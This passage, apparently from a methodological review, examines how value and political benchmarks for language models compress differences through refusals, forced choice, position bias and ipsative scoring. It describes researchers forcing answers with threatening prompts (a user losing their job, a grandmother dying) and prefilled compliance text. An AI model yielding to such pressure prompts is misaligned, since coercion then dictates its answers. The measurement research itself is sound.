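
The two findings are compatible because a quarter of the compass is a large area. Each axis runs from −10 to 10. On economics, Grok 4 averaged −0.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −6.5, with standard deviations between runs of 0.4 and 0.7 respectively. Counting models by quarter therefore shows near-unanimity, even though their coordinates make them easy to tell apart. In this case the compression came from the coarse summary rather than the questionnaire.

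However, running the same prompt ten times rules out only randomness in the model's output. A position bias would recur across runs just as a political view would. Sakhawat and colleagues' other questionnaires allow a stricter test. If the economic scores reflect the models' economic views, a second questionnaire on economics should rank the models in much the same order. The correlation between the Political Compass and SapplyValues was only 0.55, too low to be explained by random variation in scores averaged over ten runs. Grok 4 scored slightly left of centre on one and right of centre on the other.

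Refusals can also make a model recognisable. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Sha, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. The models shared a pattern of high scores on traits such as agreeableness and low scores on dominance, but they differed on 19 of 20 dimensions. Repeated runs of one model were much closer to each other than to runs of other models.

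The share of questions without a usable answer ranged from 1.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2. When Sha and colleagues grouped the runs by model, they used these missing answers as well as the scores. That is sensible for identifying a model, but a model can be recognisable by its refusals without having distinctive values.

Huang, Lu and Cai ran the most demanding retest, which checked whether a model's peculiarities persist across languages. Eight models gave a total of 1.1 million answers to questions about up to 105 stories in six languages. Averaging over opposite wordings and the order of the options removed much of the effect of answering habits.

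They then removed the pattern that all the models share by subtracting the models' average score for each story and language. After that, they subtracted each model's own overall average. An invented example with two models shows why this helps. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how strongly each model condemns an act.

| | Clear violation | Contested act | Acceptable act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, English | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
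| Model B, English | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Model A, German | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Model B, German | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Model A's raw English scores correlate slightly more with model B's German scores (0.97) than with model A's own German scores (0.96), so matching by raw correlation picks the wrong model. After the subtraction, each model has the same scores in both languages: 0, −0.1 and +0.1 for model A, and 0, +0.1 and −0.1 for model B.

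Huang, Lu and Cai compared 48 profiles, one for each of eight models in each of six languages, and found the closest match for each profile. When models answered by choosing a letter that stood for a full statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did", the closest match was the same model in another language in 39 cases, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Without the subtraction, this happened in 25 cases.

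This is good evidence that small differences between models can be real, since neither randomness nor a preference for the first option would easily produce it. But the result varies by model. After the subtraction, GPT-6.1 sol's profiles correlated at 0.69 to 0.97 across languages, while Qwen3.8-27B's correlated at only 0.14 to 0.50.

The number of correct matches fell from 39 with lettered statements to 15 when the models replied in a free sentence, possibly because more of the free-sentence scores were at either end of the scale (81 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the lettered statements). Extreme scores give less detail for recognising a model.

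The type of story also mattered. On acceptable acts, a model's correlation with itself in another language was 0.79, while different models in the same language correlated at 0.69. On clear violations, the figures were 0.43 and 0.46, so models no longer agreed more with themselves than with each other. Every model condemned these acts, another case of the ceiling effect. A benchmark made up only of clear violations would have made the eight models look interchangeable, even though they differed on other stories.

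### Does the benchmark separate models known to differ?

If a benchmark gives similar scores to models that someone has deliberately made different, its similar scores for ordinary models are weak evidence that those models agree. Researchers can test this with Wachter and colleagues' politically fine-tuned models, or with models primed with a particular value before the test.

Huang, Qin and colleagues ran an experiment that can serve the same purpose. They told four of their models to pick the action that best expressed a named value. The models chose the intended action 88.7 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. When the models instead had to play a person who held the value, no model's accuracy fell by more than 3.9 percentage points on average. So a model that strongly favoured power would score very differently on this benchmark from one that didn't.

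Suppose a model chooses the power option in 3 per cent of all questions, and in 34 per cent when it plays someone who prizes power. The benchmark can then detect some differences, but a difference between ordinary models would be much smaller. Mixing the two sets of answers would test whether the benchmark can detect smaller differences too. Replacing a random 5 per cent of the model's ordinary answers with answers given in the role raises its score to about 4.6 per cent. With 15,000 questions, the standard error is less than 0.2 points, so the rise would be clear. With 107 questions, it is about 2 points, and the rise would be indistinguishable from noise. Repeating this with different proportions would show the smallest difference that a benchmark can detect.

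Role-play is an easy way to create known groups, but it can make a questionnaire look more valid than it is. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) told seven models to answer as members of eight groups, such as older people or people on the political right. They used cosine similarity to compare the resulting changes in Schwartz values with real differences in the European Social Survey. The similarity is 1 if the changes point in the same direction as the human differences, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

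On a standard 40-item Schwartz questionnaire, the average was 0.60. The changes were also more than three times as large as the human differences, relative to the spread of scores across values. The average was −0.03 when Song and colleagues measured how likely the models were to give particular replies to real requests. For the right-wing role, the score was 0.70 on the questionnaire and −0.69 on the replies. The models could evidently fill in the questionnaire as a conservative would, but their replies did not shift to match. A questionnaire can therefore separate role-played groups without measuring anything that affects the model's advice.

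### Do the scores predict what models do elsewhere?

Researchers have two ways to test whether value scores predict behavior, and the results are easy to confuse. They can check whether a single model acts most on the values it rates highest, or whether the models that score highest on a single value act on it more than other models do. Only the second test, which compares models, bears directly on compression.

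In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues compared each model's answers to the 40-item questionnaire with its own choices of action. The average correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people, so the match is weak in people too. The "divergent action" in the paper's subtitle refers to this gap within each model, not to differences between models. The models' choices were, if anything, more alike than their questionnaire answers, on which Gemini's average correlation with the other models was 0.70.

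Song and colleagues also compared scores within each model. They used real requests and ready-made replies from *Value Portrait*, a benchmark in which Han and colleagues had used people's ratings to link replies to values. For each of eight open models, they calculated how likely the model was to write each reply, then averaged the log-probabilities for each value. The 40-item questionnaire agreed well with a shorter 21-item version (average rank correlation 0.74), but less well with the reply probabilities (0.31).

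Human participants in the *Value Portrait* study did tend to identify more with replies that matched their questionnaire answers. Song and colleagues think that models do well on questionnaires because they recognise what each item is about. When the researchers asked models whether an item measured a given value or personality trait, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.69 for the 40-item questionnaire and 0.09 for the realistic replies.

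They tested this explanation by rewriting the questionnaire to make the values less obvious. In the original version, the value an item measured explained 53 per cent of the variance in a model's ratings. After rewriting, it explained 43 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The effect was clearer on a personality questionnaire, where the share fell from 49 to 24 per cent.

Training models to follow instructions made them more responsive to these cues. In four pairs of models, the value each item measured explained 42 per cent of the variance in ratings before this training and 61 per cent after it. On the rewritten items, this share hardly changed. Models may therefore also score alike because training taught them all to recognise a question about kindness and give the approved answer, even if they give different advice.

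However, the probabilities of replies are an imperfect measure of behaviour. Replies that express the same value had probabilities no closer together than those of randomly grouped replies, so the measure may be too noisy to correlate strongly with anything. The models also didn't write the replies themselves, although Song and colleagues showed that the replies were reasonably typical of what the models might write. They also showed that correcting for length didn't remove the gap between the two methods.

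*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality, and on a task related to each. For sexism, for example, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people who differed only in race.

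None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour as it should. For sexism and racism, the correlations ranged from weakly to strongly negative, so models with better questionnaire scores tended to behave worse. With 17 models, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.48 to be distinguishable from chance, so the weak ones could be due to chance. Compression could explain correlations near zero, because scores that barely differ can't predict much, but it doesn't explain the strongly negative ones.

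Sakhawat and colleagues found no link between a model's economic score and its errors in labelling the political slant of news articles (r = 0.065). This is a weaker test of prediction, since a left-leaning model might still label articles accurately. The reference labels also described the publisher rather than the article, so some answers counted as errors may have been correct for the article.

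### Should ratings, choices and free text form one profile?

Questionnaire answers are only weakly linked to behaviour, so it is doubtful that a benchmark should combine different kinds of answer. Many studies do this by converting all the answers to Schwartz values and averaging them. *STONIC* tests whether this is justified, using 5,144 situations and 35 open-weight model set-ups. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote a response of its own.

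Ratings predicted choices to some extent. In the 17 set-ups with enough usable data, the typical model chose the response it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Ten of the 17 met all of the study's conditions, including consistent results across four collections of situations.

The value profiles were less consistent. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.43 between ratings and free text. For example, GLM-4.7's highest values were stimulation and benevolence in ratings, self-direction and benevolence in choices, and security and achievement in free text.

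No set-up met the conditions for claiming that two kinds of answer share one profile, because too much data was missing. *STONIC* required valid value scores for at least 80 per cent of the material in every collection, but the software that identifies values in text often found no values. The study therefore leaves open whether a single profile exists.

The profile from free text also depends on the software used to analyse it. One system found no values in 47 per cent of the responses, while another found several values in 96 per cent. Three people who labelled a sample of 200 agreed only moderately. A low correlation between ratings and free text could therefore come from the model or from the software.

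Merging the answers can itself compress scores. If models differ equally in all three kinds of answer, and r is the correlation between one kind and another across models, then:

variance of the merged score = original variance × (1 + 2r) / 3

When r is 0.5, merging removes a third of the variance between models, and when r is 0, it removes two thirds. Some of the lost variance is noise, but some may reflect real differences between models. A model that rates tradition highly but ignores it in its advice would get the same merged score as one that does the reverse. Separate profiles for ratings, choices and free text would distinguish the two models.

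## Forced choice: removing the option to abstain

Under forced choice, the model has to pick or rank the options on offer. It has no way to refuse or give a middle answer, so those responses disappear from the data. Some researchers treat the resulting answers as preferences that hedging had hidden. Critics reply that the format produces many of these apparent preferences.

### How researchers force an answer

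Researchers usually force a choice by instructing the model to pick an option. A typical prompt in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes two states of the world, asks which one the model would prefer and ends with 'Please respond with only "A" or "B"'. Another version lets the model reason before it gives a letter. A questionnaire can also force a choice by leaving the midpoint off its scale.

If a model still declines, researchers can ask again or write the start of its reply. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) did both in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They began five models' replies with a statement of compliance and repeated each query up to 100 times until they got a valid answer. They got one in more than 90 per cent of trials.

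Researchers can also read the model's probabilities for the options instead of its reply. *Social Priors* (2026) has the model choose one of two tasks and carry it out, and measures its preference from the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of the reply. This distinguishes a 55–45 preference from a 95–5 one, which a single answer can't do, but it can also hide a refusal. If a model gives "A" a probability of 12 per cent, "B" 8 per cent and the words that would open a refusal 80 per cent, comparing only the two letters shows a 60 per cent preference for A.

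None of these methods removes a ceiling effect. Every model will still answer that returning a lost wallet is right, and a model can still give every virtue the top rating on a scale without a midpoint.

Forcing a choice may not undo the compression that refusals cause. Suppose two models would decline 80 per cent of questions that set honesty against loyalty, and would choose honesty in 90 and 30 per cent of the rest, respectively. If their forced answers follow the same leanings, their scores will be 60 points apart. But if they answer the questions they would have declined arbitrarily, half for honesty and half for loyalty, they will score 58 and 46 per cent. The gap shrinks by four fifths, as it would if a scorer had entered the midpoint for every refusal, but with forced answers nobody reading the data can see which ones were arbitrary.

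### The Political Compass without forcing

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues made the main objection to forced choice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). They studied the Political Compass Test, which asks how strongly a respondent agrees with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and offers four answer options with no neutral one. Of the 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

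Röttger and colleagues first left that instruction out. They gave ten models the statements and the four options, and counted an answer as valid if it chose exactly one. They then added four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest included a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die.

| Models | Valid answers without forcing | Effect of forcing |
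|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid under all four instructions |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Worked best with the mildest instruction |
| Llama 2 13B and 7B | 45.2% and 6.5% | Complied with plain instructions, but not with threats |
| GPT-3.5, two versions | One answer in total | At least 80.6% valid |
| GPT-4, two versions | None | Few or no valid answers |

In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, but 63 also gave arguments for both sides and 22 gave arguments for one. Only 6 refused to answer at all. Forcing the model to choose therefore usually replaced a discussion of the question with a single answer. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes sides only when forced, the side it takes doesn't justify conclusions about the model.

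The forced verdicts also depended on small changes in wording. Röttger and colleagues worded the opening question in ten ways, for example asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". They tested Mistral 7B v0.1 and GPT-3.5, the two models that had given the most valid answers. Mistral's economic and social scores moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), and GPT-3.5's moved by a similar amount. Both shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral to 14.

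Finally, the two models wrote about the statements in free text, for example as a blog post. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it chose from the list but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

The free-text prompts in this last comparison also told the models to take a clear stance, which weakens it as evidence against forced choice. It shows that two ways of forcing an answer give different results, but not what the models would have written without any forcing. Every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, so a general tendency to agree with listed statements, or to disagree in prose, could explain much of the change. Röttger and colleagues mention the second possibility. They recommend testing models in the situations that prompted the concern, with many variations in wording,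 and limiting conclusions to those situations.

### Newer models

The models in that study are old, and some later ones answer much more readily. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) gave the same test to Aya, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and found that 0.3 to 1.8 per cent of the English answers were unusable. Others still decline often, depending on how the researchers ask. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro refused in 8.8 per cent of conversations that asked directly for its opinion. It refused 83.6 per cent of the time on a Swiss voting questionnaire in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026). The same study found that Gemini refused 98 per cent of questions about Swiss referendums when they were brief and in German, but 13 per cent when they came with full context.

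Models are still sensitive to wording. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), since updated with newer models, measures how well survey answers agree across prompts. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The average across three rewordings was 0.80 for GPT-5.4, 0.76 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and 0.68 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The older GPT-4o scored 0.96, so newer models are not always more stable.

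Scoring models by the probabilities they assign to the answer options doesn't make the results stable either. When *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) scored the Political Compass this way, changing the language, the instructions or the order of the options shifted the results of all seven models with more than a billion parameters.

### How a habit comes to look like indifference

The order of the options can determine a forced answer on its own. Researchers usually deal with this by counterbalancing, which means presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose three models choose between honesty and loyalty many times:

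| Model | Chooses honesty when it comes first | Chooses honesty when it comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours honesty | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Has no preference | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |

In either order alone, the third model's answers appear to show a complete preference for honesty or loyalty. Averaging the two orders stops its habit of choosing by position from favouring either value, but also makes that habit look like indifference, so the model's result is exactly the same as the undecided second model's.

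Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, call this pattern position lock. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, such as workplace trade-offs, and asked for a single letter. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 in each order. Won and colleagues then calculated how far the choices departed from an even split:

decidedness = average over the dilemmas of 2 × |share choosing one side − 0.5|

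The result is 1 if a model always chooses the same side of each dilemma and 0 if it splits evenly on every one. A dilemma also counted as locked if the model mostly gave the same letter in both orders of the options.

| Model | Decidedness | Locked dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 of 18 |
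| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | 18 of 18 |

A model with no preference would sometimes give the same majority letter in both orders. With 20 answers per order, the probability is about 34 per cent, so about 6 of 18 dilemmas should look locked even if the model has no habit of favouring one letter. The counts for DeepSeek and Opus are too high to be explained by chance, but Sonnet's could be.

Opus's decidedness was 0.17 on the 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other 7, so its overall score of 0.34 is not typical of either group.

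Position lock also depended on how Won and colleagues ran the model. Opus was locked on 11 dilemmas when they used Anthropic's command-line program, 7 when they switched to the company's direct programming interface, and 4 when they enabled reasoning. For DeepSeek, the number of locked dilemmas fell from 18 to 4 when reasoning was enabled, and decidedness rose from 0.06 to 0.63. Reasoning can't explain all of the change in Opus, because its decidedness had already risen from 0.34 to 0.66 with the switch to the direct interface, and it reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts even with reasoning enabled.

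The change in scores shows that the first scores were poor evidence of neutrality, though Won and colleagues don't claim that the later ones are the models' true values. A benchmark that used only the first set-up would have compressed the scores of Opus and DeepSeek towards 50 per cent, however different their priorities were.

Differences in direction are more trustworthy, because a locked model averages about 50 per cent and so will rarely appear clearly on the opposite side from another model. Won and colleagues discarded every score within 10 points of an even split, and Grok-3 and GPT-5.5 were still on opposite sides of ten dilemmas.

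### Could always picking A mean "I don't mind"?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets position bias as a way for models to express indifference. When GPT-4o chose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car, it picked option A in both orders. When the sum was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, it chose the car. *Utility Engineering* also reports that averaging over both orders made a model's other choices much easier to predict.

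The money example is good evidence that the habit expressed indifference, because the habit determined the choice only where the two options were close in value. The improvement in prediction is weaker evidence, because averaging would help whether the habit expressed indifference or hid a slight preference. Indifference is also a poor explanation for DeepSeek, which locked on all 18 dilemmas but took clear sides on most of them once it could reason.

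Changing the stakes can help distinguish the two cases. If a model picks the first option when honesty would make a friend miss a promotion, the researcher can raise the stakes to the friend losing a job, then lower them to mild embarrassment. The model should change sides if it is near its tipping point, and keep picking the first option if it is only following a habit.

### Separating the stance from the form of the question

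When a model must answer yes or no, three features of "yes" can affect its choice: the word itself, its usual position as the first option, and the fact that it affirms what the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these effects in 1.35 million trials with ten recent models and 20 moral dilemmas.

Asking a model opposite questions about the same act ("Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?") separates its stance from its tendency to answer "yes", as in Huang, Lu and Cai's test with moral stories. This tendency ranges from −1, for a model that always answers "no", to 1, for one that always answers "yes".

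Huang then reversed the printed order, which splits the pull into a part due to the word and a part due to its position. Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B isolated a further tendency, to affirm whatever the question proposes. These are the results for three models with reasoning turned off:

| Model | Total pull in yes-or-no questions | Due to the word | Due to position | Tendency to affirm, with neutral labels |
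|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias toward the word "no" and toward whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna had the largest tendency to affirm of any model in the study, yet it would pass an ordinary check that compares opposite questions. More reasoning reduced that tendency to 0.22 but left the total bias almost unchanged, so the ordinary check would have missed the improvement too.

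These effects were largest on dilemmas where a model was split almost evenly between the options, and they disappeared where it strongly favored one. This fits the example of the car and the money. If a model abstains mainly on close questions, forcing an answer therefore risks adding the responses that formatting influences most.

Huang also asked for decisions without offering labelled options. The models described in their own words what they would do, and two other models independently classified the replies. Both classified 97.5 per cent of the 23,035 replies as committed to one course of action, and they never disagreed about which one. For the typical model, the resulting stances correlated at 0.87 with those from numerical ratings.

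So these models did not need lettered options to decide. This is compatible with the high rate of invalid answers in Röttger and colleagues' study, where the prompts asked for an opinion on a political statement. Huang asked what the model would do in a specific situation, used much newer models, and excluded two dilemmas about animals from the main analysis because some models refused them.

### Does a forced answer reveal a preference?

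*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, gives the usual defence of forced choice, which is that training teaches models to hedge when asked for a value judgment, and a forced comparison reveals the leanings behind the hedging. A second, practical argument is that a model helping a user choose between two job applicants often has to recommend one, so it is useful to know which it would pick.

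Slama and colleagues provide the best support for this defence. They had five models choose between every pair of 72 entities that a user might donate to, and ranked the entities from these choices. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on where to donate. The ranking from this advice had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the first ranking for every model.

That figure probably overstates the link between preferences and advice, since the advice also came from forced choices between pairs. But the preferences also predicted how the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the entities, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.91. When Slama and colleagues no longer wrote the start of each reply, all five models refused more often to give advice about the entities they preferred less. The forced preferences therefore predicted a different kind of behaviour, which would be unlikely if they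 were only a product of the format.

The models' preferences did not consistently predict their accuracy on reading-comprehension questions where a correct answer would earn money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one was less accurate for them, and two showed no clear relationship.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this more directly. They used forced choices to work out how each of seven models ranked outcomes such as lives saved in different countries. The rankings were consistent enough to predict, on average, 94 per cent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts after being told that the best entry would bring about an outcome they ranked high or one they ranked low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the text written for the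 high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the judges could detect better work.

This rules out the strong claim that forced choices reveal goals that motivate the model in everything it does. It is less of a problem for a value benchmark, since a translator can prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. Together, the two studies suggest that forced choices predict other choices and advice about the same options, and that using them to predict anything else requires separate evidence.

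### When neither option wins

The deeper objection is that respondents sometimes prefer neither option. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) makes this argument about people, who often judge by several priorities at once. A person choosing between saving a thousand strangers and saving their mother is in conflict, because two strong priorities favor opposite options. The same person is indifferent between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag, because none of their priorities gives them much reason to choose either.

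Flanigan and Si distinguish these states with two sums over a person's priorities:

total evidence = sum of (weight × size of the difference between the options)

net evidence = sum of (weight × difference, counted as positive for one option and negative for the other)

Suppose a person gives equal weight to saving more lives and to protecting family. The first value favours the strangers by 0.9 and the second favours the mother by 0.8, so the total evidence is 0.85 but the net evidence is only 0.05. For the sandwich and the bag, both figures are close to zero. A standard analysis of forced choices uses only the net evidence, so it treats an agonising decision and a trivial one as nearly the same.

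To test how forcing a choice affects the results, Flanigan and Si simulated people who settled such cases by tossing a coin, following their most important priority, or favouring whoever was most like themselves. An algorithm estimated the weights of their priorities from these forced answers, with errors between 14 and 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Compared with the best available decisions, those based on the estimated weights lost at most 2.6 per cent on average, but the worst single decision lost between 17 and 39 per cent.

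A value profile is supposed to show the weights, so errors in them matter more for a value benchmark than the average quality of the decisions. A forced-choice test could therefore predict most of a model's decisions well and still misstate its priorities.

Letting the simulated people say they were undecided made learning faster. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. It was 0.16 with forced answers, even when people resolved their indecision exactly as the algorithm assumed, and 0.34 when the algorithm discarded the undecided answers. The advantage depends on honest reports, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say "undecided" to save effort. The very high neutral rates that Mahajan and colleagues found suggest that models might overuse the option too. *Social Priors* keeps abstention in the analysis by treating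 opting out as another option with its value fixed at zero, so a task with a positive score is one the model would rather do than decline.

Evidence that language models have competing priorities of this kind is mixed. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models make forced choices about jokes, city populations, radioactive isotopes and whom a runaway car should hit. Some choices were circular. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

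Random variation around a single ranking can't easily produce such patterns. If a model picks X over Y 70 per cent of the time and Y over Z 80 per cent of the time, a single ranking with independent noise implies that it will pick X over Z at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did.

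The rankings needed to explain a model's answers are not necessarily separate sets of values. They may also reflect patchy knowledge or changing methods of comparison. It took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to explain OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two cities was larger, even though values have no bearing on that question. Only one was needed to explain Gemma 4 31B's answers about the runaway car.

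Forced answers are still worth collecting for situations where a model will have to choose, because they measure something close to its behaviour there. They are much weaker evidence of a model's preferences on questions where it would otherwise abstain.

### What a forced-choice report should state

Suppose a benchmark reports that a model chose honesty over loyalty in 60 per cent of forced choices. That figure could be the average of 62 per cent when honesty was listed first and 58 per cent when it was listed second, or of 95 and 25 per cent. In the second case, the order of the options affected the answer far more than the values did. A report should therefore give the result for each order as well as the average. Won and colleagues also recommend publishing the share of locked items next to any measure of decidedness, and comparing that share with the one expected by chance.

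Repeat consistency should be measured as how often the model picks the same value for the same item across repeated runs in both option orders, because a position bias recurs across runs just as a preference would. Reports of this figure should include the settings used, including the program used to reach the model and whether the model could reason before answering.

Measuring the unforced refusal rate requires a second run of the same items without the forcing instruction. Refusals, answers such as "it depends" and unreadable replies need to be counted separately, and someone has to check that the software hasn't misclassified any of them. In Won and colleagues' data, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined one dilemma in 26 of 40 replies, often with a sentence such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The software found a letter in each of these refusals and recorded it as the model's choice.

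## Ipsative formats: ranking values against each other

A forced choice between honesty and loyalty shows which of the two a model favours. Ipsative formats extend this comparison to all the values being measured. An ipsative score shows how a value stands relative to the same respondent's other values, so a gain on one value is a loss on another. A normative score places respondents on a common scale so they can be compared with each other. The psychologist Raymond Cattell took the term "ipsative" from the Latin *ipse* ("himself"), as Brown and Maydeu-Olivares explain in *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (2011).

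Ipsative formats are attractive for value benchmarks because a model can't rate every virtue 7 or answer 4 throughout. But they only guarantee differences between the values in one model's profile, and a benchmark also needs differences between models.

### Two ways to make scores relative

*How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) defines data as ipsative when every respondent's scores add up to the same total. Researchers can produce such scores by calculation or by changing the questions.

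The calculation is mean-centring, the usual subtraction of each respondent's own average, after which every profile adds up to zero. Here are four invented models on a 7-point scale:

| | Honesty | Loyalty | Tradition | After subtracting the model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7 | 6 | 5 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Model B | 5 | 4 | 3 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Model C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Model D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0, 0, 0 |

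If model A really gives all three values more weight than model B does, for example by raising moral objections more often when it helps a user, the centred profiles don't show the difference.

Models C and D also end up identical, although one endorses everything strongly and the other is neutral or avoids the question. Model C may well put honesty above tradition, but its ratings don't contain that information, so subtraction can't recover it.

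In an ipsative format, the model ranks statements in small blocks, with each statement in a block representing a different value. In a block of three, the value ranked first usually gets 2 points, the second 1 and the third 0. Each block adds 3 points to the total, so after twenty blocks every model has 60 points, however it answered.

Ranking can help with a ceiling effect because it collects new information. Model C has to put honesty, loyalty and tradition in order, and that order can reveal a preference if the model has one. If it has none, the order may depend on where the statements appear in the list, as in other forced answers.

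### What a constant total does to comparisons

Ipsative scores work well for comparing one respondent's values with each other. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use them this way to tailor a language model's advice to its user. They had 959 people in the United States fill in a 57-item questionnaire on 19 Schwartz values, then subtracted each person's average from their scores, so a negative score means the person endorses that value less than their average. For each request, software rates how relevant each value is (0, 0.5 or 1) and multiplies the rating by the person's score. The two values with the highest products then guide the advice.

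Suppose someone who scores +0.8 on security and −0.5 on stimulation asks whether to leave a steady job. If both values are fully relevant, multiplying each score by its relevance gives 0.8 and −0.5, so security should guide the answer. This holds whether or not the person cares more about security than their neighbour does.

Comparing models does require that kind of knowledge. Suppose one model rates honesty 7, loyalty 4 and tradition 4, and another rates all three 4. After centring, the first model scores −1 on tradition and the second scores 0, although both rated tradition 4. The first model's high rating for honesty pushed its tradition score down. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares repeat Hicks's (1970) example of scientists who score low on aesthetic interests. Their theoretical interests are so strong that some other score has to be low, so the low aesthetic score doesn't mean they care less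 about beauty than other people do.

The constant total also creates negative correlations between values. If the total never varies, its variance is zero, and the variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. For k scales with equal variance v and an average correlation r:

kv + k(k − 1)rv = 0, so r = −1 / (k − 1)

The average correlation is therefore −0.5 for three values, −0.25 for five and −0.11 for ten, whatever the respondents are like. This can mislead anyone testing Schwartz's theory on language models, because the theory predicts negative correlations between values on opposite sides of the circle. With ten ipsative scores, the arithmetic alone would, on average, produce a correlation of −0.11 between two values such as benevolence and power.

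The covariances between ipsative scores and any outside measure must also add up to zero. If a researcher correlates ten value scores with how often models deceive users, and honesty has a negative covariance with deception, the covariances for the other nine values must add up to a positive number, even if none of those values has anything to do with deception. Some of the correlations used to test whether value scores predict behaviour would therefore be artefacts of the ranking format.

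Brown and Maydeu-Olivares show the effect in data from 219 call-centre operators. The operators took a questionnaire on 16 work-related traits, all of which should help in the job. When the researchers scored the choices ipsatively, flexibility and persuasiveness correlated negatively with the operators' bonuses (−0.21 and −0.14). On ordinary ratings of the same statements, every significant correlation was positive.

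Centring can compress differences between models too. If the values have equal variance across models and an average correlation of r with each other, then:

variance after centring = original variance × (1 − r) × (k − 1) / k

Centring subtracts each model's mean rating from its rating of each value. With ten values and a correlation between them of r = 0, this removes only a tenth of the variance. When r is 0.8, because models that rate one value high tend to rate them all high, it removes 82 per cent. Suppose that, in this second case, the true variance is 0.20 and the error variance is 0.05, which gives a reliability of 0.80. Centring reduces the true variance to 0.036 but the error variance only to 0.045, since errors on different values are mostly independent. Reliability falls to 0.44, which means that more than half of the remaining variance is error.

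The original 0.80 was too high if the differences in level came only from a habit of using high numbers. But if the models really differ in how much weight they give to values in general, centring removed most of what the benchmark had measured. Readers can't tell which explanation is right from the centred scores, so benchmark developers should publish each model's average rating next to its centred profile.

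### Recovering levels from choices

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares argue that these problems come from the scoring rule, not the format. Giving 2 points for first place treats a relative judgement as an absolute one. A respondent may rank an honesty statement first in one block and last in another without being inconsistent, because the other statements in the two blocks differ.

Their alternative is Thurstonian IRT, which combines item response theory with a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. It works in five steps.

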